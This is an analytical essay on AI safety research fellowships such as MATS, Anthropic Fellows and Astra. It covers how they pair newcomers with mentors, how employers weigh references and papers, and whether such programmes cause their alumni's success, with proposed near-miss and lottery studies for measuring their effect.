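AI safety is a small field. In a report on its winter 2023–24 cohort, the research fellowship MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers. Employers therefore often know a newcomer's senior coauthor and can ask what the newcomer is like to work with, instead of guessing from an author list. Many newcomers meet that coauthor through a fellowship, so what the senior name conveys depends partly on how the fellowship brought the two together.

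### How MATS pairs fellows with mentors

MATS has run since late 2021. It gives each fellow a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Most fellows work on a research project they define with that mentor in the early weeks. The next cohort will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS will pay its fellows $6,400 a month, cover their housing, meals and travel, and give those with technical projects up to $16,000 a month for computing.

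Applicants to MATS start with a general form, which includes short-answer questions and a 20-minute reasoning test, and name two referees. In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, those who advance take one or two standard tests of research taste and coding. They then apply to individual streams, which are groups of projects under one or more mentors. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank those they would like to work with. MATS combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own to decide who gets an offer.

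An analysis of application data by MATS (2026) found that about 2,200 people applied in the summer 2026 round. AI models graded the early stages, which removed nearly three-quarters of the applicants. Mentors considered the remaining 600 or so and chose about 120, roughly one in five, to receive offers.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and more over Slack. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan and get past obstacles. They usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end.

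Fellows can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80 percent of those who do. For the summer 2026 cohort, it said it would decide based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. About three-quarters of fellows stay on, so the extension makes up around 60 percent of fellows' total time in the programme. A fellow can therefore work with a mentor for closer to a year than three months.

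MATS also has to choose the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to mentor about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected room for only 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the researchers. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas. MATS called this a "chain of trust", in which it selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows. It did not name the advisers, and one reader replied that outsiders could not trust the criteria without names or more detail.

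### Four other fellowships

Other programmes pair newcomers with mentors, but differ in length and in how senior the mentors are. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch projects to the fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 percent of them have published work from the fellowship. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship with its own researchers as mentors. Its fellows get credits for the company's models but no access to its internal systems.

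Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. Applicants need at least two referees, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages them to include one from the centre's network. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so the senior name on a SPAR project may belong to someone who was a newcomer a year or two earlier.

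| Fellowship | Length | Support | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 more months | $6,400 a month, housing, meals and computing | A research project and a presentation |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the mid-2026 cohorts, plus computing | A public output, such as a paper |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | A monthly stipend and computing | A paper, benchmark or dataset |
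| Astra, empirical stream | September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month, plus computing | A research project with a mentor |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | Guidance from a mentor | A project, with a final event for safety organisations |

### What employers want to know

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, found that organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. The organisations felt they could not risk a hiring mistake, so they wanted people who needed little supervision.

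They gave the most weight to their own or a trusted colleague's experience of working with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A recommendation from a known AI safety researcher counted for far more, because the reader knows the researcher's standards and can compare what he or she says about different people.

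An invented example shows why calibration matters so much. Suppose one candidate in five is strong. A generous professor gives top marks to 90 percent of strong students and 80 percent of the rest. A stricter mentor gives top marks to 60 percent of strong fellows and 10 percent of the rest. Suppose also that 90 percent of strong fellows and 60 percent of the others publish a paper, which means that 66 percent publish overall, close to Anthropic's figure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate is strong is then

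(0.2 × a) / (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b)

where a is the share of strong candidates who have the reference or paper, and b is the share of the others who have it.

| What the employer knows | Strong candidates who have it | Others who have it | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 20% |
| Top marks from the generous professor | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| A published paper | 90% | 60% | 27% |
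| Top marks from the stricter mentor | 60% | 10% | 60% |

An employer learns almost nothing from the professor's praise because almost everyone gets it. If most fellows publish a paper, an employer also learns little from seeing one listed on a CV, but would learn more by reading it.

Mentors' judgements suggest that being able to publish is quite different from being able to get hired. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought that 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. So mentors expected at least 20 fellows to be able to publish well but not to get such an offer, and an employer could not easily identify those fellows from their papers.

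The interviews are limited evidence because they record what employers say they rely on, and nobody checked whether people hired on a calibrated reference turn out better than others. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions. It also has an interest in the result, since it runs a fellowship whose main selling point to employers is that mentors observe fellows for months. References count for less on teams that build safety measures into commercial AI models, which recruit mostly from engineers already at the company.

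Employers also told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Even a mentor with good judgement may not be able to tell by the end of a fellowship. Some suggested that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

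A calibrated reference does not fit neatly into any of the three explanations for why eminent coauthors help. A mentor who recommends a fellow is reporting months of observation, whereas the reviewers who favoured Vernon Smith's manuscript were judging it by his name. The mentor may not have taught the fellow anything, and the fellow may have been just as good beforehand. The reference can still change the fellow's career, because employers might overlook a talented person whom no trusted colleague has watched at work.

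### What readers can learn from a first paper

Fellowships work hard to produce papers with the fellow's name first. When Anthropic announced its programme in 2024, it aimed for every fellow to finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS often get funding to finish their projects after the main programme, which usually leads to such a paper.

A fellow listed first on a machine learning paper has, by the usual convention, done most of the work, but may not have had the idea or made the difficult decisions. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start and fellows have about a week to try them out. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on key milestones. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity, mentors assign the direction and fellows choose the tactics. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows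 choose any project the mentor considers useful and viable. Any of these arrangements could produce a paper with the fellow first and the mentor last, but a fellow who chose the problem has shown more than one who carried out someone else's plan.

Contribution statements, in which authors describe who did what, help readers interpret author lists. The 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* came out of the stream that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind led at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. It showed that one direction in the internal activity of chat models controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Of its seven authors, Andy Arditi is first, Oscar Obeso second and Nanda last. According to the contribution statement, Arditi led the project and the writing, he and Obeso ran the experiments, and Nanda was the main supervisor. The statement also credits the fifth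 author, Nina Panickssery, with first proposing the search for such a direction, which readers could not tell from the order of the names.

Even so, the statement doesn't show how independent the fellows were. It credits Nanda with guidance and feedback, which could mean a short weekly meeting or constant correction. An employer who wants to know would have to ask him. He is in a good position to answer, because he could compare the people he admitted with others who had done the same exercise. That winter he took 30 people into a month-long training phase that ended with a research sprint in pairs, and he admitted 10 to the main programme, mostly on the results.

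Sometimes the mentor's own organisation hires the junior researcher, so it doesn't need to ask anyone else about them. Over 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time to work on safety. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* includes an account by Aryan Bhatt, who says his mentor, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, taught him a lot about doing good research. Bhatt then got a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team, and he has since become an Astra mentor. Michael Chen worked with the evaluation group METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. In both cases, the organisation had already seen the person's work when it made the offer. Constellation chose these accounts to advertise the programme, so they can't show how common such outcomes are.

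A public paper still has the advantage that anyone can read it. A mentor's private opinion helps mainly with employers who know the mentor, while a paper can also impress a university department or a company outside the field. It lets a newcomer without a well-known mentor compete on the quality of the work. Employers who rely mainly on references from people they know will tend to miss such newcomers.

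### Referees and the chance of a place

References also matter earlier, when people apply to fellowships. MATS selects about 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and its advice page lists credible references among the qualities of the strongest candidates. An analysis of application data from May 2026 examined how much difference references made.

The analysis has no named author, but MATS staff almost certainly wrote it, since it draws on internal records, including mentors' evaluations, and recommends changes to the next selection round. It also describes classifying referees as "Sanyu-side" work, and MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* identifies him as the person who runs the application process.

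MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI system to sort the referees of 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 by where the referees worked. An applicant counted as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
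| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

Having a referee at an AI safety organisation made the largest difference. (The accompanying text puts government referees among those with a negative effect, but the figures show the opposite.)

Part of the gap arises because the 7.2 percent includes 412 applicants with no referee on record, many of whom probably dropped out or failed an early stage. Mentors ranked only three of them. Among applicants who had referees but none at a safety organisation, mentors ranked 8.9 percent (137 of 1,541), which narrows the gap from about 12 points to 11.

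The advantage was still there among the applicants in the empirical track who reached the mentors. For them, MATS reports an AUC of 0.568, a measure of how well a trait separates two groups, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. For a yes-or-no trait the AUC is

0.5 + (share of ranked applicants with the trait − share of unranked applicants with it) / 2

Ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have a referee at a safety organisation, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 21 points.

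This fits what employers told MATS about calibrated references, because mentors can read the references and are more likely to know referees who work in safety. But people with such a referee have usually already worked with someone in the field, and mentors may have liked that experience instead. The analysis also recorded only where referees worked, so a lukewarm reference from a safety researcher counted the same as an enthusiastic one.

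A separate MATS analysis, *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, looked at whether fellows with such referees did better once they arrived. It used the previous cohort because mentors had not yet evaluated the summer 2026 fellows. It found that 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, compared with 7.31 for 54 fellows without one. For 59 fellows, the scores that MATS's central reviewers had given their applications explained 18.3 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings. Adding whether the fellow had a safety referee left that figure unchanged.

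The reviewers had already scored applicants' motivation to work on AI safety, and a referee in the field may have told MATS little beyond that. References may still help, since a modest effect would be easy to miss among 59 people, all of whom had been admitted. If a safety referee helps people get in, those admitted without one must have impressed the selectors in some other way, so fellows with and without such a referee will look more alike than applicants with and without one did. The result also doesn't cover the reference that a mentor writes at the end of a fellowship, which is the kind employers said they valued most.

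### What fellows think they gained

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni, and 123 replied. Of these, 32 said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through professional connections, 21 through a reference from their mentor and 13 through one-to-one support from MATS staff. MATS wrote in its summary that résumés and connections dominate the list and that alumni named skill less often, but skill has the highest count here.

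The summary would be more accurate if it grouped the answers. Résumés, connections and mentors' references all concern how other people see a fellow or whom the fellow knows, and together they received 75 mentions, against 32 for skill. Some alumni must have named more than one benefit, so the 75 mentions came from fewer than 75 people. Whether or not the answers are grouped, alumni credit the programme both with teaching them and with making them easier to hire. However, people who do well are more likely to answer such a survey, and none of the listed benefits reflects the view that they would have succeeded anyway.

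The 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated themselves from 1 to 10 at the beginning and end of a ten-week programme. Their ratings rose most, by an average of 1.93 points, for breadth, meaning how well they understood the research of major alignment organisations. The average gain was 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for "theory of change", an account of how their work would reduce the risks from AI.

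Taste is the quality Zuckerman's laureates most valued in their masters. On this scale, MATS defined 5 as being able to tell when a project is stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 as usually being able to find and pursue good directions independently. The average gain of 1.35 is a little under half the gap between the two, which would be impressive for ten weeks if the ratings were accurate. But fellows rated themselves, and people who have just worked hard on something tend to think they have improved. Some gave themselves lower ratings at the end, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. Mentors also rated fellows, but only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show whether fellows improved.

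Mentors may not have caused most of the gains. The median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over the programme. Thirty-eight percent of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the others chose their peers. Fellows could also pick up breadth, which improved most, from seminars and one another.

At the end of the programme, over 60 percent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. The employers MATS interviewed almost two years later put less weight on publications than on direct experience of working with someone. Some fellows may have been thinking of PhD programmes or grants, for which papers matter more. Others may have underestimated how much their mentor's opinion would count. Only a few wrote in other obstacles,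 including a lack of recommendation letters and connections with senior researchers.

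## Whether alignment fellowships create success or select for it

In its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that its 446 fellows had coauthored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. About 80 percent of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS chose these fellows from a much larger number of applicants, and the figures would look much the same whether the programme had made them successful or had only picked people who would have succeeded anyway.

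### What the headline figures count

In an earlier advertisement, MATS specified that the 80 percent referred to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which excludes the people who had the least time to find a job. Figures collected sooner after a programme are lower. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, which had 36 fellows, MATS found that 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work.

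The 2025 alumni survey gives a higher figure. The percentages in MATS's table add up to roughly 101 of 106 alumni working at an AI safety organisation, although the accompanying text gives 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also places about 86 of the 106 at a leading AI company, which is hard to believe. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, instead of asking them directly. He concluded that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. He calls the result directional because he judged what counted as safety work by eye, without a formal definition. People who have left the field are also probably less likely to list the fellowship on their profile.

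If Clay's figure is roughly right, the 80 percent is weaker evidence for MATS in particular. Some of the nine fellowships mainly place people in jobs and others mainly do research, yet the average fellowship keeps about the same share of people in the field as MATS does. They may all work equally well, but a simpler explanation is that people who apply already want to work in AI safety, and that most of those good enough to get in find a way to do so.

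Clay also found that 21.5 percent of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship. If someone does two fellowships and then gets a safety job, both programmes can count that as a success, but their placement figures don't show which fellowship mattered.

Paper counts have a similar problem. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 31 of the 33 fellows who stayed on for the sixth cohort's extension had published something, compared with 26 of the 42 who did only the main programme. The extra months probably helped, but MATS chose whom to keep, and fellows with a promising paper had the most reason to stay. Counts also depend on how long fellows have had to publish. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published after about six months.

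### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, SPAR, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship, had published about their results. The auditor estimated that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
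| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. It did not define such roles or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that people who seemed to move into the field after the camp might have done so without it, because they were already interested.

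When a programme has no comparison group, readers can't tell how its alumni would have done without the programme, though it may still work. These programmes are small and young, and few of their staff have any training in evaluation. But they reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and email addresses, so they already have most of what a comparison would need.

The audit has had some effect. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps and was not among the 17, published an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to funders. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

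### What alumni think would have happened

Programmes that discuss what their alumni would have done without the fellowship ask the alumni themselves. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 replied (46 percent). Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently.

If none of the alumni who did not reply worked on alignment, the share for all alumni would be 36 percent (0.78 × 0.46), and if all of them did, it would be 90 percent. The true share is probably nearer the middle, but the survey alone can't show where.

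MATS also reported that 78 percent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68 percent of respondents had published any alignment research during or since the programme, so the 78 percent is presumably a share of those who had, or about 38 people. MATS did not report the two answers separately, and they are quite different. Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance of never writing the paper could reasonably choose "possibly".

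Alumni are probably good judges of whether a particular paper would exist without the programme, because many wrote theirs with a mentor they met through it. It is much harder for them to know what they would have written instead. A fellow who would otherwise have spent the summer in a university laboratory might have published a different paper there. All 38 could therefore be right about their own papers even if the programme made no difference to how much they published.

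Respondents reported more modest effects on speed and quality. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Eight percent said it had made the publication much better.

MATS also found that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor considers this possibly the most important finding in the survey, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But these alumni may have been willing to come unpaid because they expected to learn a lot.

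A few alumni in the 2024 survey reported downsides. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another found the experience slightly negative because it made them feel that they didn't belong in the field.

### MATS's reply

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, has answered these criticisms at length. He says the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and was never to pick only people who would have failed without it. MATS looks for the strongest applicants, then gives them a mentor, colleagues and computing power so that they can do as much as possible. Since MATS pays less than a permanent job at a safety organisation and carries less prestige, he presumes that anyone with a better option would take that instead.

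He also argues that critics are wrong about what would happen without programmes like MATS. He thinks newcomers would look for grants, settle near other safety researchers and email possible mentors without knowing whether any would answer, and organisations would still find it hard to grow. Many rejected applicants are very capable, he says, and still can't find anything better.

Some of the best evidence for this view is about individual organisations. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training, said something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

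Kidd's point about better options shows that MATS is better than what its fellows could otherwise do that summer, but not where they would be two years later without it. Getting people into jobs sooner is still a benefit, and a comparison group could measure it. Suppose everyone near the cutoff eventually gets a safety job, fellows after 12 months and rejected applicants after 24. At 18 months, only the fellows would have jobs, and at 30 months there would be no difference. The fellowship would have given the field an extra year of work from each fellow, which matters a great deal if, as Kidd believes, only a few years remain before AI systems match people at most tasks.

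Kidd rejects the auditor's suggestion that the richest programmes are the least open. MATS has the most money of the 17 programmes and publishes a lot. He thinks AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was having trouble raising funds. He says Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has evaluated MATS in detail several times but never published the results, and he expects it did the same for other large grantees.

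These evaluations may be good, but outsiders cannot check them, and choosing among possible grants is a different task from estimating what would have happened without the programme. One critic compared Coefficient Giving to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends health programmes but relies on specialists to measure whether they work.

Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one, and says he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest, but he doubts that many people could do it well. The field aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which nobody can observe directly, and researchers still disagree about whether some of the best-known safety techniques have helped. This is a good reason to be cautious about counting papers or jobs as impact, but a weaker objection to measuring whether fellows get jobs and publish papers they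 otherwise wouldn't have, because anyone can observe jobs and papers.

### What a placement adds

Even a fellow who would never have got a safety job without the fellowship may not add much to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good. Suppose 100 fellows get jobs. If 60 would have got one anyway, the fellowship accounts for the other 40. If employers would have filled 30 of those 40 roles equally well, the field gains 10 good hires.

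Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed talent shortages in AI safety, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026. She thinks the field mainly lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and employers told MATS much the same. If so, most junior roles would have had other good candidates. But nobody has published figures on how long vacancies last or how often hiring searches fail. Also, fellows who start organisations create jobs instead of filling them.

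Fellowships can also help employers find suitable people, even if they don't change who succeeds. Mentors thought that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. An employer who trusted that judgement would need to assess two or three fellows to find one suitable person. If only one in twenty of the original applicants were good enough, an employer hiring directly from the applicants would need to assess about twenty. Hiring fellows would therefore save small organisations with few senior staff a lot of time.

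This is a strong argument for fellowships, and it means that selection isn't always wasteful. The auditor accepted it and suggested asking hiring managers what it would otherwise have cost them to find the same person. Still, a three-month fellowship is an expensive way to screen people. In summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals. If screening were most of the benefit, the four-week trials that some employers want would provide much of it for less.

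### How well applications predict performance

Selection can explain fellows' success only if the selectors can tell who will succeed. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications included a coding test, education and reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained | After correcting for the number of traits |
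|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | about 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | about 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | about 12% |

The last column is a calculation from MATS's figures. Any model with several traits and few people will fit partly by luck, and the usual correction is

corrected share = 1 − (1 − share explained) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of fellows and k the number of traits, which appears to be five for the seventh cohort and nine for the other two. MATS wrote that applications explain less than 25 percent of the variation in every cohort. Its own figures for the eighth and ninth cohorts are higher than that, but the corrected ones are not.

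MATS concluded that applications can identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". For example, MATS found in three cohorts that applicants with high coding test scores were more likely to get in, but once admitted they received no better ratings than anyone else.

It would be a mistake to infer that the test, or the application as a whole, says nothing about applicants. As with the comparison of referees, the ratings cover only people who got in, who resemble one another on whatever got them in. Suppose a score explains 25 percent of the variation in performance among all applicants, a correlation of 0.5. If a programme admits the top 6 percent by that score, the scores of those admitted will be only about 0.38 times as spread out as the scores of all applicants. The correlation among them is then

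(0.5 × 0.38) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.38²) ≈ 0.21

and the score explains about 5 percent of the variation in their performance. The same score that was useful for choosing among 2,200 people would look almost worthless among the 120 who got in. MATS's actual process is less extreme, because mentors made the final choice and did not simply follow a score. But the low figures for fellows can't show how well applications would predict performance among everyone who applied.

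Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together, so they may largely reflect a general impression of the fellow. Mentors also learn things from interviews and work tests that the analysis left out, so their own rankings may be better than the application data suggest, though nobody has tested that.

### Just above and just below the line

A noisy ranking makes it harder for a programme to choose the best people, but easier to compare fellows fairly with rejected applicants. If selectors could rank applicants perfectly, the last person admitted would always be better than the first person rejected. With a noisy ranking the two are nearly interchangeable, so any later difference between them is more likely to come from the fellowship.

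One senior researcher looked back on 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared early impressions with later ones on a ten-point scale. The average rating had barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If 1.37 is the typical error in a rating, someone who is 0.2 points better than a rival would be rated higher about 54 percent of the time, and someone three points better would be rated higher 94 percent of the time. So a rough ranking can separate strong applicants from weak ones and still be almost random among those near the cutoff.

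The auditor proposes comparing applicants on either side of that cutoff. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and the second would be publications. Researchers could find both on public profiles, without a survey, so people who did badly would not drop out of the data. Programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications, such as past applicants' consent.

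The simplest comparison treats applicants just above and just below the cutoff as equal. A regression discontinuity design allows for the possibility that those slightly above it are slightly better. It fits the relationship between application scores and later outcomes on each side of the cutoff, then measures the jump in outcomes there.

MATS would need to adapt either version because it has no single cutoff. Each stream ranks its own applicants, so someone rejected from a popular stream could have a better record than someone admitted to another. Researchers would have to compare applicants within the same stream, or at least across similar streams.

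According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors, more than the 600 or so in MATS's overview. Mentors tested, interviewed or ranked 519 of them. They ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Those 63 near misses are the obvious comparison group. A larger group would have to include some of the 330 people whom mentors had considered seriously but chosen not to rank, and who were probably weaker.

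MATS did have a strict cutoff at an earlier stage, when AI-graded scores determined which applicants reached the empirical track's mentors. A regression discontinuity at that cutoff would reveal very little, even with hundreds of people on each side, because mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants they saw. People just above the line were almost as unlikely to become fellows as people just below it.

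Some rejected applicants also get in on a later attempt. About 26 percent of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS found that streams ranked 15.2 percent of them, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Applicants who narrowly miss out may also join another fellowship. If a quarter of them join a similar programme, a fellowship that raises the chance of a safety job by 24 percentage points would produce a gap of only 18 points between them and accepted applicants (24 × 0.75).

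Programmes might also run this study privately and publish it only if they liked the result. To prevent that, they could publish their outcome measures and analysis method before looking at the data. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in could record the outcomes.

### How many people a study would need

The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose half of the near misses would be working in AI safety after 18 months. With n people on each side, the smallest difference that a simple comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

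2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For 120 people on each side, this is 2.8 × 0.065, or about 18 percentage points. Four times as many people halve it.

A regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomized trial because the people admitted are also the ones with higher scores, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of the score. If scores are evenly spread on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many people for the same precision. With the same number of people, the smallest difference it can detect is about twice as large.

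| People on each side | Simple comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 25 points | 50 points |
| 120 | 18 points | 36 points |
| 480 | 9 points | 18 points |

A fellowship that raised the chance of a safety job from 50 to 60 percent would probably appear to do nothing in a comparison with 120 people on each side. A programme could easily mistake this for evidence of failure, even though a gain of 10 points would be well worth having. A regression discontinuity limited to the 63 people on the waiting list would reliably detect the effect only if every fellow got a safety job.

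Reaching 480 on each side would take four cohorts of MATS's current size. Other programmes could contribute applicants, but the result would then be an average over fellowships that may differ a lot. MATS received between 878 and 1,454 completed applications for each of the four cohorts before summer 2026, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, but most of those applicants were far from the cutoff, and the selection process has changed since.

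### A lottery for the last places

Drawing lots among close candidates would remove the need to adjust for scores. MATS could admit its 60 strongest candidates as usual, then draw lots for the other 60 places among 120 people whom mentors found hard to separate. Comparing the 60 who won places with the 60 who didn't could detect a difference of about 26 percentage points in one cohort. Detecting a difference of 9 points would take eight cohorts.

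Kidd opposes this. He describes mentors as MATS's main clients. They volunteer their time, the best of them want to work only with the best people, and MATS can't make them accept anyone. Strong mentors are also much rarer than strong fellows, so a poor match wastes scarce mentoring time. Results would arrive slowly, because the outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. He doubts the answer would change much in the meantime.

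The objection about mentors is strongest for a lottery among all qualified applicants. It is weaker if each mentor picks most fellows and names two people they would welcome for the last place, with a lottery deciding between them. If MATS is right that ranking near the top is mostly guesswork, mentors would lose very little. Mentors may doubt this, though, and one who has interviewed both candidates may have good reason to.

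As the auditor replied, the objection about time doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, because their outcomes already exist. Kidd's urgency is arguably a reason to do such a study, since the study wouldn't slow down any cohort or deprive anyone of a place.

Some people think it unfair for the best applicant to lose a place by chance. A lottery limited to closely matched applicants avoids this. Losers could also receive a certificate saying they had qualified, which would give them some of the fellowship's credibility. Comparing them with fellows would then be more informative about the effects of training and contacts, but less informative about the full value of becoming a fellow.

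### The few fellows who matter most

A more basic objection to cutoff studies and lotteries for the last places is that they would leave out the best few participants, for whom fellowships exist. A member of ML4Good's staff said that a course of 15 people is mostly for the top three, who often have more impact than the other 12 together. The organisers admit the others partly because they can't be sure in advance who the top three will be. MATS staff wrote in the discussion of the summer 2023 programme that the top one to five fellows might plausibly account for most of the impact.

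The auditor answers that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. Both sides could be right about the facts. Suppose three fellows would each produce 20 units of useful research without the programme, and the other 12 would produce 3 each. If the programme raises the output of the top three by 10 percent and everyone else's by 50 percent, it adds 6 units through the top three and 18 through the rest. If it raises everyone's output by 50 percent, it adds 30 units through the top three and still 18 through the rest.

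A near-miss study could estimate only the second number in each pair. That estimate would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places. Whether the programme should exist at all depends more on its effect on people like Apollo's founders, and the only evidence of that so far is their own accounts.
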